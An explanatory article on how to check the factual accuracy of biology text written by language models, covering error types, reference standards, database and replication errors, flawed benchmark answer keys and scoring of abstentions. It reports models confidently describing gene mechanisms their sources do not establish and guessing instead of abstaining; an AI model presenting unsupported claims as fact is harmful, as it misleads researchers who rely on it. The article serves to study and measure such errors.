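# Checking the factual accuracy of AI-generated biology

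## What can be false in AI-written biology, and why it is hard to see

Biologists increasingly use large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text from patterns in large collections of writing, to summarize papers, describe genes and interpret experiments. The text reads well and is often right, but its false sentences usually look just like the true ones. Checking it therefore means comparing it with something outside the text, such as a database, a published paper or a measurement.

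For example, the sentence "CSK directly activates SRC" is false, but nothing in its grammar or tone shows that. CSK and SRC are real human proteins, and they do interact directly. Only the verb is wrong, because CSK inhibits SRC.

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a product, usually a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape and does a job in the cell. A pathway is a series of molecular interactions that carries out a process, such as passing a growth signal from the cell's surface to its nucleus. An annotation is a database note on what a gene or protein does.

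CSK and SRC are both kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to proteins. In human SRC, a phosphate on the amino acid tyrosine 419 switches the protein on, and a phosphate on tyrosine 530 switches it off. CSK adds the phosphate at 530, according to the review *Regulation, targets and functions of CSK*. The tail of SRC that carries this phosphate then binds to another part of SRC and holds the protein in an inactive shape, as *The Tyrosine Kinase Csk Dimerizes through Its SH3 Domain* describes. SRC and its relatives sit at the cell membrane, while CSK mostly floats in the fluid of the cell, so other proteins have to bring CSK to the membrane first (*Role of Non Receptor Tyrosine Kinases in Hematological Malignances* names several). None of this is obscure, and even before anyone had identified CSK, researchers suspected that the tail keeps SRC inactive, because the cancer-causing viral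 form of SRC lacks the tail, as *Dissection of the catalytic and regulatory structure-function relationships of Csk* recounts.

Phosphorylation often activates a protein, which may be why the false sentence sounds natural, but CSK inhibits proteins by phosphorylating them. *Comparative Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models for Extracting Molecular Interactions* (2023) found that language models of that time tended to confuse activation with phosphorylation when naming the relation between two molecules in a passage.

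### Kinds of error

The unit of checking is the claim, a single statement that someone can judge true or false by itself, with its species, tissue and conditions attached. A checker is the person, program or model that gives the verdict. A hallucination is false or unsupported content that a generative model presents as fact. *ReFACT* (2025), a test built from corrupted science text, notes that researchers have used the word inconsistently. *HAD* (2025) applies it both to output that is factually wrong and to output that is unfaithful to the text a user supplied. Output can have one of these faults without the other. A model summarizing a paper may add a true fact from elsewhere that the paper doesn't support, or accurately repeat a false claim that the paper does support.

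False claims in AI-written biology take at least six forms, and CSK and SRC can supply an example of each:

| Kind of error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | "CSK inhibits SRC with the help of the protein SRCIN7." | SRCIN1 exists; SRCIN7 does not. |
| Wrong direction of effect | "CSK activates SRC." | CSK inhibits SRC. |
| Wrong species or strain | "CSK phosphorylates human SRC at tyrosine 527." | 527 is the position in chickens; in humans it is 530. |
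| Association reported as mechanism | "This tumor contains a lot of SRC, so SRC is driving its growth." | The amount alone does not show a cause. |
| Dropped condition | "CSK inactivates SRC wherever CSK is present." | CSK has to reach the membrane first. |
| False citation | A correct sentence about CSK, with a reference to a paper on another protein | The paper does not back the sentence. |

Invented names attract the most attention, but are probably now a smaller problem than real names used in the wrong place. In *PathGround*, Ye (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, 229 lists of genes and asked which pathways each list pointed to. Ye then checked the answers against KEGG and Reactome, two databases that list the member genes of each pathway. On average, 96.7% of the pathways existed, but only 70.8% shared enough genes with the list to justify the answer. For a list of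 fifteen genes from the TCA cycle, a central part of energy metabolism, plus a few from an immune pathway, GPT-4.1's answers included "Interferon Signaling," a real Reactome pathway that contained just two genes on the list. Searching for a pathway's name would expose an invented pathway but not this kind of error. Ye tested only one model, on artificial gene lists, and the share of justified answers ranged from about 50% to 85% under alternative rules for how much overlap to require, but under every rule it was lower than the share of pathways that existed.

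An LLM can also confuse one real name with another. *REPAIR* (2026), a paper on scientific search, documents cases in which an LLM mixed up the proteins BCL1 and BCL2, or CDK4 and CDK6. The names in each pair differ by a single character. Errors of direction are just as easy to make. To obtain false claims for a test, *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) took 36 entries from SIGNOR, an expert-reviewed database of which proteins activate or inhibit which, and reversed the effect in each.

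When AI-written biology names the wrong species, the rest of the text is often correct, because related animals have nearly identical proteins. Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko (2026), in *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation*, trained a small language model to write annotations from protein sequences, then had a GPT model grade 1,444 of them against the expert-written ones. Half of the annotations with a perfect score for function named the wrong organism. One gave the function of a pig protein correctly, word for word, but labeled the protein as human.

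In microbiology, it is easy to mistake association for mechanism. A bacterium can carry a resistance gene without being resistant to the antibiotic, and a species can be more common in sick people without causing the sickness. Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics*, warn about both mistaken inferences but do not measure how often models make them. Ye counted a related error, in which the model's reason for naming a pathway treats membership in the pathway as activation. Only 1.3% of GPT-4.1's reasons contained a plain activation or causal claim, and another 7.4% mixed such language with more careful wording. The count relied on a list of verbs, so it missed subtler phrasing.

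Dropped conditions look more common. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. The most frequent slip was turning a finding about a stated number or share of people into a statement about people in general. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for LLM summaries as for expert-written summaries of the same medical articles. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the odds overall. These models are now old, and some, notably the Claude models, did much better than others. A broader conclusion is not always false, but someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that the original was narrower.

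Citations can be false even where the biology is right. When Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko's model cited papers, 96.9% of its annotations included at least one PubMed number missing from the expert-written entry. PubMed is the main index of biomedical papers, and its numbers are arbitrary, so no model could work one out from a protein sequence. A script can find numbers that match no PubMed record. Ang and colleagues also describe citations to real papers that do not support the claim, and a person or program has to read the paper to catch those.

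### Why fluent prose gives no warning

Faulty machine-written text used to read badly, which gave readers some protection. Biomedical text simplification, the automatic rewriting of medical text in plain language, shows how that protection disappeared. Many early tools followed fixed procedures, such as swapping a hard word for an easy one. *A survey of automated methods for biomedical text simplification* (Ondov, Attal and Demner-Fushman, 2022) still counted 22 chiefly procedural tools and 10 chiefly neural ones, which learn from examples. Procedural tools mostly made grammatical errors and kept the facts. Neural tools often produced perfect grammar, and their errors were chiefly factual, according to *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025).

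That article reports on two competitions, in 2023 and 2024, in which AI systems rewrote the abstracts of biomedical papers and experts graded the results. Graders rated 98% of the outputs they judged in 2023 as perfectly fluent, and the organizers stopped scoring fluency in 2024.

In the same competitions, the most fluent systems were generally also rated as highly factual, which is evidence that fluent text is not especially likely to be false. In one blind comparison, the best system scored 97.7 out of 100 for accuracy, while rewrites by human experts averaged 96.2. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of similar work on patient leaflets, also found that accuracy was generally high but varied between studies.

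This is good news about rewriting, but it applies only partly to other uses, because the systems were given a correct text to work from. Graders checked the output against the abstract and deliberately not against medical consensus, so a mistake copied from the abstract would have counted as accurate. Fluency was also a poor guide to which system to trust. Two systems with nearly the same fluency score in 2023 scored 70.5 and 94.4 for faithfulness to the source. Even when rewriting a single sentence, systems occasionally produced large, convincing hallucinations. Ondov and colleagues worry that these will do more harm once readers have learned to trust a system that is usually right.

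Without a source text, a weak model can do far worse and still write fluently. In Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko's test, 42.6% of the annotations scored zero for function, usually because the model had written a good description of a different protein. Their model is tiny by current standards, so the rate is weak evidence about leading systems, but the failure shows that a model can be wrong without becoming vague.

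Cautious wording is also a poor signal of whether a claim is supported. In Ye's test, 93.8% of the reasons given for unsupported pathways used cautious language, compared with 91.2% of the reasons given for supported ones.

Experts can miss subtle errors in text about their own field. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists from several fields to judge an LLM's answers about papers the scientists had written. They readily noticed wrong or incomplete answers but tended to overlook subtle hallucinations and bad citations until they had a list of error types to work through. An earlier test, BrainBench, showed neuroscientists two versions of an abstract, the original and a coherent one with altered results (*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes the design). *Large language models surpass human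 experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that language models picked the original more often than the experts did. BrainBench measures the ability to predict results, not to check facts, but it suggests that a specialist can miss a wrong finding in a coherent abstract.

### Three questions a check can ask

If the prose shows no sign of error, a checker has to ask whether the output is internally consistent, whether a source supports it, or whether it is true of the organism. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

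A consistency check compares a model's answer with its other answers, with other models' answers, or with other parts of the same answer. The simplest version asks the same question several times. This can expose confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that change when the model is asked again. Measures such as semantic entropy look for them by tracking how much the meaning of the answers varies. Repeating the question does not expose a consistent error, which is a wrong answer that the model gives each time. If a model always gives the false answer "CSK activates SRC," ten identical answers add no evidence about CSK.

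A support check tests whether a given source backs a claim, not whether the source is right. For a claim about CSK, the source might be a SIGNOR entry or a review article. The check uses evidence from outside the model, but databases and papers contain errors, and a correct source may concern another species or cell type.

Biological ground truth is what is true in the organism, and people know it only through measurement. For the CSK claim, that could mean measuring SRC activity in human cells with and without working CSK. Ye's study shows how much the answers to the three questions can differ. Shuffling the order of the genes should change nothing, but GPT-4.1 gave the same set of pathways after shuffling only 27% of the time. A standard statistical overlap test gave the same answer in any order, and the databases supported 97.9% of its pathways. Even that test establishes only that the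 genes belong to a pathway, and it would take an experiment to find out whether the pathway was active in anyone's cells.

Systems biologists, who build mathematical models of living systems, have long distinguished similarly between verification and validation. *Modeling and simulation of biological systems from image data* describes verification as asking "am I simulating the model correctly?" and validation as asking "am I simulating the correct model?" *Making Models That Matter* (Hancock, Anton and colleagues, 2026) describes verification as establishing that the code implements the equations and gives correct numbers, and validation as comparing the model's output with experimental data that its builders did not use during development. A model can pass verification but fail validation. *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository*, which covers a large public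 collection of these models, states that verification does not consider whether a model faithfully represents the biology.

A consistency check resembles verification in that neither involves observing the organism. It is weaker because verification compares a simulation with written equations, often in a case with a known exact solution, and there is no such specification for what an LLM should say about CSK. The terms can also mislead, because AI researchers often call comparing a claim with evidence "claim verification," which is closer to what a systems biologist would call validation.

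Validation has limits that carry over to AI-written text. Hancock and colleagues note that validation holds only for a particular use, so a model that predicts a cell's steady state well may fail to predict changes over time. Validation also requires comparison data, and the available data may poorly represent the system being modeled. *Credibility, Replicability, and Reproducibility in Simulation for Biomedicine and Clinical Applications* notes that in clinical neuroscience these data often come from rodents, and sometimes from tissue slices.

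### The order of work

Checking therefore starts with choosing a reference standard, the record that stands in for ground truth, such as a database, a body of papers, a dataset or an experiment. The next step is to build a test from claims with gold labels, the verdicts that the test treats as correct. Its designers have to watch for contamination, the presence of test answers in a model's training data, because a model can then score well from memory. The checker then splits the text into claims, compares each one with databases and papers, and uses data or a new experiment to check those that the written record cannot settle. Where the evidence is too thin, the right output is an abstention, an answer of "uncertain" instead of a verdict.

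The last step is to measure the checker's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags, and specificity is the share of true claims that it doesn't flag. Suppose a text contains 100 claims, 20 of them false, and the checker flags 15 of the false claims and 8 of the true ones. Its sensitivity is 75% and its specificity is 90%. It misses 5 false claims, and 8 of its 23 warnings are false alarms.

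## Choosing the standard of truth

The reference standard for a claim can be a curated database, the published literature, existing raw data or a new experiment. These standards differ mainly in how much work a check takes and how many claims they can settle, and any of them can be wrong.

A curated database contains entries that experts have read and approved. One example is Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of the protein catalog UniProt. Software annotates the rest, called TrEMBL. Raw data are measurements that other researchers have shared, such as the activity of every gene in a set of tumor samples.

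| Standard | Time to check one claim | Coverage | How it can be wrong | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated database | Seconds | Good for names, sequences and well-studied proteins; thin on conditions and recent work | Wrong, copied or outdated entries | Names, species, established functions and interactions |
| Published literature | Minutes to hours | Widest, including recent findings | Results that other labs can't repeat | Mechanisms, and claims that hold only under certain conditions |
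| Existing raw data | Hours to days | Only what someone has measured | Mislabeled samples; associations that look like causes | Amounts, locations and correlations |
| New experiment | Weeks to years | Any testable claim in principle, very few in practice | Faulty materials, too few samples, the wrong conditions | New or disputed claims about causes |

The times are only rough guides. A single topic can call for all four standards. A database entry is enough to check that CSK inhibits SRC. Checking whether it does so in a particular kind of immune cell means reading papers, since databases often leave out such conditions. Existing measurements can show whether colon tumors contain less CSK than healthy tissue. Finding out whether extra CSK would slow those tumors takes an experiment, unless someone has already done it.

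### What stands behind a database entry

People and automated checkers such as GeneAgent usually consult databases first, but two entries that look alike can be based on very different evidence.

The Gene Ontology (GO) is a shared vocabulary for describing what genes and their products do. Each GO annotation links a gene to a term, such as "protein kinase activity," and has an evidence code that records how the annotator arrived at the link. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts the codes into six groups: experiments, evolutionary trees, computational analysis, statements by a paper's authors, judgments by curators, and automatic annotation.

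The code IDA, "Inferred from Direct Assay," belongs to the first group. It means that the cited paper contains a physical measurement, such as a microscope image showing where a protein is in the cell. Readers can check the result in the paper. The code IEA marks an electronic annotation, which nobody has reviewed individually and which readers generally can't trace to an experiment.

Most electronic annotations come from three methods. In the most comprehensive one, curators link a GO term to a sequence pattern shared by a group of related proteins, and software gives the term to every protein that matches. Another method translates UniProt keywords into GO terms, and the third copies an experimental annotation from a gene to its counterpart in a related species.

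An electronic annotation is therefore a prediction that a protein does what its relatives do. The prediction is often correct, but evolution can change a protein's function without changing most of its sequence. About a tenth of human kinases, for example, lack parts that a working kinase normally needs, and many of them don't function as enzymes. A checker that compares an AI-written claim with an electronic annotation is comparing one prediction with another. The two may not be independent, because the language model may have learned the claim from the same database.

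Some computational inferences are stronger. GO's evolutionary annotations also extend results from tested proteins to untested ones, but curators review them, and users can trace each one to the experiments behind it.

The Gene Ontology Consortium and TAIR, a database for the plant *Arabidopsis*, differ on whether to treat the codes as a ranking. The Consortium's wiki page *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* says they cannot serve as a measure of an annotation's quality. In TAIR's *GO Annotation Details*, curators count an enzyme function based on an assay as more significant than one based on a computer's prediction. Both positions seem reasonable. A badly run assay still gets the code IDA, and a prediction can be right. The code therefore doesn't settle whether an annotation is true, but it shows the checker whether there is an experiment to look up.

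Measured error rates also favor human review. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes and colleagues, 2009) examined 37 enzyme families with extensive experimental evidence. It compared the function each database gave a protein with what the protein's sequence could support. In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In TrEMBL, GenBank's main protein collection and the pathway database KEGG, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six larger groups containing these families. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the annotations in at least one database were wrong. Most errors were overpredictions, meaning annotations more specific than the evidence justified.

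Those enzyme groups contain close relatives with different functions, which makes them unusually easy to mislabel, so the rates don't describe whole databases. The databases have also changed a great deal since 2009, but mislabeling persists. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) tested 122 representative proteins from a single enzyme class in the laboratory and concluded that at least 78% of the sequences in the class were misannotated. They also found that nearly 18% of all sequences in BRENDA, a large enzyme database, had no resemblance to any experimentally tested member of their assigned class.

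### When the record is missing

Databases can also have no entry on a subject. UniProt listed the human gene LENG8 without a function, although five papers on how it works appeared in 2025 and 2026. They describe a protein that helps keep faulty RNA, the working copy of a gene's instructions, from leaving the nucleus. A checker that treated missing entries as evidence that a claim was false would have rejected a correct sentence about LENG8's function.

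Databases mostly record what proteins do. GO curators can record that a protein does not have a function, but they rarely do, and entries that curators have rejected are one of the few other sources of recorded negatives. When a function is missing from a protein's entry, it usually means that nobody has looked for it or that the result hasn't reached the database.

The LENG8 example comes from *Affinage* (Di Bernardo and Cheeseman, 2026), an attempt to fill such gaps on a large scale. The system searches for papers on each human gene and has one language model read the abstracts and keep only findings with direct experimental support. A second model writes a description from those findings alone. The system covered 19,293 genes. For 2,807 of them, it produced a description where UniProt's function text was empty or no longer than 60 characters.

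UniProt falls behind because people have to read the papers and write the entries, while new papers keep coming. A third of the findings that Affinage extracted cite work from 2020 or later, though the study doesn't measure the delay in years. Where both UniProt and Affinage had a substantial description, another language model rated Affinage's better in 99.1% of the comparisons it could decide, but this rating judged the text and didn't test it against biology. A separate check found that the abstracts supported about 98% of Affinage's claims. The system used only abstracts, so it could miss details that appear later in a paper.

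Affinage extracted nothing for 42 genes that had a function with experimental backing in UniProt, even though it had retrieved relevant papers. Another 1,514 genes had no substantial description in either source. For most of the genes Affinage couldn't describe, published research doesn't yet establish how they work.

Language models have sometimes described mechanisms that their sources don't establish. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman tested several versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 20 genes for which the retrieved papers established no mechanism. Opus 4.5 described a mechanism for 19 of them. Versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 each did so for only one.

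### How published claims held up

A checker can avoid a database's delays by reading the papers directly, but other scientists can't reproduce some published results. Three large projects give an idea of how often this happens.

The most favorable figures come from research on the immune system of the fruit fly *Drosophila*. In *A Retrospective Analysis of 400 Publications Reveals Patterns of Irreproducibility Across an Entire Life Sciences Research Field*, Lemaitre and colleagues (2025) looked for later evidence on 1,006 claims from papers published between 1959 and 2011. They found that 61% of the claims had been verified, 7% had been challenged, and 24% had never been independently tested. The rest had mixed or partial support.

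Among the claims with a clear outcome, about nine in ten held up. The true share may be lower, since scientists who fail to repeat a result often don't publish the failure. The team also ran its own experiments on 45 of the untested claims, and 38 did not reproduce. If the team picked claims that already looked doubtful, the failure rate for all untested claims would be lower. Still, the fact that nobody has contradicted a claim doesn't show that it is sound.

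The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published from 2010 to 2012, but completed only 50, from 23 papers. No paper described its experiments fully enough for another lab to design a protocol from the text alone. Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, judged the results by five criteria. Replications succeeded on at least three of the five 40% of the time when the original paper had reported an effect, and 80% of the time when it had reported none. The median effect was 85% smaller in the replications than in the original experiments.

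Prominent cancer papers might be unrepresentative, because journals favor surprising results. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative instead drew its experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers in general. The experiments used three common methods: a cell survival test, a gene activity measurement and a maze test of anxiety in rodents. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2025) reports 97 valid replications of 47 experiments. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion, and the original effects were on average about 60% larger than those in the replications.

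These figures don't measure the share of published claims that are false. A replication can fail because the second lab used slightly different cells, or because the true effect is too small for the new experiment to detect. The fly study also used an easier test than the other two, because a broad claim, such as that a certain gene helps flies fight fungi, can hold up even if one of the experiments behind it doesn't.

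For checking AI-written text, the number of independent groups that have found the same thing matters more than the number of papers that repeat it. Ten reviews citing one experiment add little evidence beyond the experiment itself. Claims about the size of an effect need more caution than claims about its direction, because effects shrank so much in both replication projects.

Raw data let a checker bypass the authors' interpretation, but not their mistakes in handling samples. In *Whose sample is it anyway?*, Toker, Feng and Pavlidis (2016) compared the recorded sex of people in gene-activity datasets with the activity of genes whose activity differs between the sexes. In 46% of the datasets, at least one sample didn't match its recorded sex. A new experiment avoids these inherited errors, but it costs much more and can introduce new ones.

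### An answer key with errors

The people who build a test for AI models also have to choose a standard, and any errors in that standard become errors in the test. The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 contributors, who supplied the questions and answers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the experts who reviewed the submissions didn't have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

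In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the 321 text-only biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using independent experts and a literature-searching agent called Crow. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). They supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*).

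One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, a synthetic element, and that it is probably neither a gas nor chemically inert.

The way the makers selected questions probably made the problem worse. Contributors competed for prizes, and a question could go forward only if leading AI models failed it. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter then removes 760 good questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 bad ones, because a model that gives the true answer to a bad question is marked wrong. The share of wrong official answers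 rises from 5% to about 21%. The same can happen in any test built from questions that models get wrong.

The exam's makers, Phan and colleagues, responded with their own review. They report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert counts against an answer, so much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may come from the rule for counting errors. Both audits found many questionable answers, but they used different standards. FutureHouse looked for conflict with published papers, while the makers looked for disagreement among experts.

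Others later revised the exam. FutureHouse released a smaller vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba had experts review all 2,500 questions, with AI models as a cross-check. They approved 668 unchanged and corrected 1,143. They marked the other 689 as uncertain because settling them would have required unusual assumptions, outside references or expertise that the team didn't have. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, 38.2% had an invalid answer.

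On the questions where Zhai and colleagues corrected the wording or the answer, models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. This suggests that errors in the exam caused many of the models' apparent mistakes. But the revisers saw models' answers while they worked, and if those answers influenced the corrections, part of the rise would come from changing the exam to match the models.

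### Why a standard needs a date and a version

The exam's makers have also kept revising it. They maintain a version called HLE-Rolling, and Scale Labs describes a release on September 17, 2026, after a year of corrections. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, replaced the original exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, the makers' refined set of 1,000 questions. The best model in that comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68%.

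A score on "Humanity's Last Exam" could now refer to the original questions or to any of several revisions, and scores on different versions aren't comparable. The errors also matter more as models improve. If 18% of the official answers are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will score about 82%. Few people would have noticed that limit when the best models scored below 10%.

Databases and papers change. In early 2024, a checker would have found little to support an account of what LENG8 does, but the same account could pass in 2026. Curators also correct entries, and journals retract papers. A useful record of a check therefore names the database, release and entry, or the paper and its version, and the date of the check. Without these details, a later reader can't tell whether two checkers disagreed or the standard changed between their checks.

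### Choosing a standard and giving a verdict

A good rule is to choose the standard that takes the least effort to consult, as long as it would probably reveal the error if the claim were false. The official list of human gene names would probably reveal an invented gene, because the list is meant to be complete. UniProt's function text can't be relied on to reveal a false claim about a little-studied protein, because true claims could be missing from it too, so the checker should go to the papers.

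A more demanding standard also makes sense when no experiment supports the database entry, when the available sources conflict, or when acting on a false claim would have serious consequences. A curated entry may be enough for a sentence in a student's notes, but a claim that will determine which drug a lab develops may deserve a new experiment. The checker should choose the standard before looking up the answer, to avoid the temptation to keep searching until some source agrees.

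There should be four possible verdicts. A claim is *supported* if the standard contains good evidence for it under the stated conditions, as with "CSK inhibits human SRC." It is *refuted* if there is good evidence against it, as with "CSK activates human SRC." A missing record justifies this verdict only if the standard is complete for that kind of claim.

A claim is *contested* if good evidence both supports and contradicts it, for example when two careful labs have obtained opposite results in the same kind of cell. The checker should then cite both results instead of picking the side with more papers. Sometimes the conflict disappears once the claim is limited to the right species or tissue.

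A checker abstains by recording the last verdict, *not known*, when the standard has too little evidence to support or contradict a claim. Nobody has established what many human genes do, for example, so a confident description of one would get this verdict. The description may turn out to be right, but it should not yet appear as fact.

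## Testing models on questions with known answers

One way to find out how far to trust a language model is to ask it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. If a model correctly names the chromosome for 90% of a random sample of human genes, it will probably get about 90% of the rest right, but the score doesn't show which of those answers are wrong. It also doesn't show how well the model would do on a different kind of question, such as whether CSK activates SRC.

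### Building the test

A score applies only to genes or organisms like those in the sample, so test designers first have to decide what to sample from. Researchers have studied a few genes intensively and most very little, so someone who picks genes from memory will mostly pick famous ones. A random draw from a complete list gives every gene the same chance of being picked. Grouping the genes by how many papers mention them and reporting a score for each group is better still.

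Suppose a model answers 95% of questions about famous genes correctly, but only 40% of questions about little-studied ones. It would score 89.5% on a test with 90 questions about famous genes and 10 about little-studied ones, but 67.5% on a test with equal numbers of each. A biologist working on a little-studied gene needs to know the model's accuracy on such genes, which neither overall score shows.

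The next step is to write questions from the reference standard. For simple facts, a script can insert gene names into a template, such as "Which chromosome is this gene on?", and take the gold label from the same database record. An expert usually needs to write questions about mechanisms. Any errors in the standard carry over into the gold labels, as they did in Humanity's Last Exam.

The test also needs false statements, because a model that agrees with everything would get a perfect score on a list of true ones. Designers can make a false statement by changing one detail of a true one, for example by reversing an effect. They then have to check that the result is false, since some proteins switch a gene on in one cell type and off in another. Invented genes or species serve a similar purpose, since the right response is that nothing is known about them.

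Test designers should keep some questions unpublished, so that later models can't have learned the answers from the test itself. They should also include enough questions to measure accuracy precisely. If a model gets 70 out of 100 right, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, it is about 3 points. Asking the same 100 questions three times doesn't help much, because it doesn't test the model on any new facts.

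### Scoring guesses and abstentions

The last decision is how to score a model that declines to answer. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, Model A guesses and gets them all wrong, while Model B declines to answer 25 and gets 5 wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Abstained | 0 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
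| Net score (correct minus wrong) | 40 | 65 |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 30% | 6.7% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions it didn't get right | 100% | 16.7% |

Someone who relies on Model A's answers will be misled much more often, even though the models are equally accurate. Measuring only accuracy also rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention.

A penalty for wrong answers removes the reward for low-confidence guesses. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). A model should therefore answer if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is 1 point, or more than 75% sure when it is 3 points. The penalty should be larger where a false claim would do more damage.

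Leading models do differ in this way. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. The test measures guessing directly, though it covers fields from law to health and isn't specific to biology. Its "hallucination rate" is the last row of the table above, with partly correct answers counted among those the model didn't get right. This rate is easily mistaken for the share of all answers that are false, which is usually much lower.

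Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that, on the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting had both the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The difference between the two figures implies that it got about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Of the questions Gemini 4 Argon didn't get right, it answered only 4% wrongly and declined to answer the rest. Its net score was still lower than Claude's, so its accuracy must have been below 70%.

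A model's knowledge and its tendency to guess can also change separately. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful, because a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. The very small model LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest rates, 8%.

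### What database access changed

GeneTuring, an early test of this kind for biology, has 16 tasks with 100 questions each, including naming a gene's chromosome, listing the genes linked to a disease, and identifying which species a piece of DNA comes from. Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, collected three answers to each question from each of ten AI systems and graded all 48,000 answers by hand. A completely wrong answer lost a point, and declining to answer scored zero.

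The study tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. But its comparison of systems with and without access to outside information is still useful.

One task was to convert gene codes from the database Ensembl into ordinary gene names. The code for SRC, for example, is ENSG00000197122, and the name can't be worked out from the code. GPT-4o got 99% of these conversions wrong from memory, but with web access it got 99% right.

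Web access hardly helped with questions about SNPs, which are single-letter differences in DNA between people. Shang and colleagues suggest that web pages seldom mention rarer SNPs. They also built SeqSnap, which connects GPT-4o to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). SeqSnap answered every question about SNP locations correctly.

Database access mattered most for matching pieces of DNA to their source. SeqSnap placed 92% of human sequences on the right chromosome and identified the right species for 85% of sequences from various organisms. GeneGPT, which connects the much weaker GPT-3.5 to the same databases, scored 91% and 84%. The other systems either scored close to zero or replied that they couldn't do the task. For these questions, access to the right database mattered more than a better language model. But GeneGPT scored 0% at translating DNA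 into protein, which its instructions didn't cover.

GeneTuring scored some tasks more strictly than others. In the task on alternative gene names, an extra wrong name lowered the score. In the disease task, the score was the share of the correct genes that the answer mentioned, so adding wrong genes didn't lower it.

### Little-studied genes and missing records

A larger test, SciHorizon-Gene, measures how a model's performance depends on the gene. Its more than 540,000 questions were generated automatically from databases and cover more than 190,000 human genes. Only about 20,000 human genes code for proteins, but NCBI's gene database also lists many other kinds, including predicted ones. In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on a sample of 2,710 questions. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of them.

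| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gene name | 67.7 | 64.7 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Synonyms | 83.9 | 82.5 | 75.0 | 60.6 |
| Chromosome | 53.5 | 44.9 | 38.1 | 14.0 |
| Gene type | 73.9 | 64.8 | 73.2 | 63.3 |
| Related proteins | 82.4 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| Where the gene is active | 55.0 | 53.6 | 45.7 | 22.7 |
| Gene Ontology terms | 43.2 | 35.5 | 39.2 | 25.4 |
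| Summary of function | 35.7 | 36.2 | 37.4 | 35.3 |
| Overall | 61.9 | 58.2 | 57.0 | 45.8 |

Models trained specifically on biomedical text did no better than general ones. MedGemma-27B, for example, scored 41.3 overall, while Gemma 3 27B, a general model of the same size, scored 47.8. Huang and colleagues suggest that papers and clinical notes contain few of the detailed gene facts that the test covers.

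A test of the effect of research attention compared ordinary genes with those whose names begin with "LOC," a provisional label for predicted genes that usually have few papers about them. Models were substantially more accurate on the ordinary genes in all three tasks compared.

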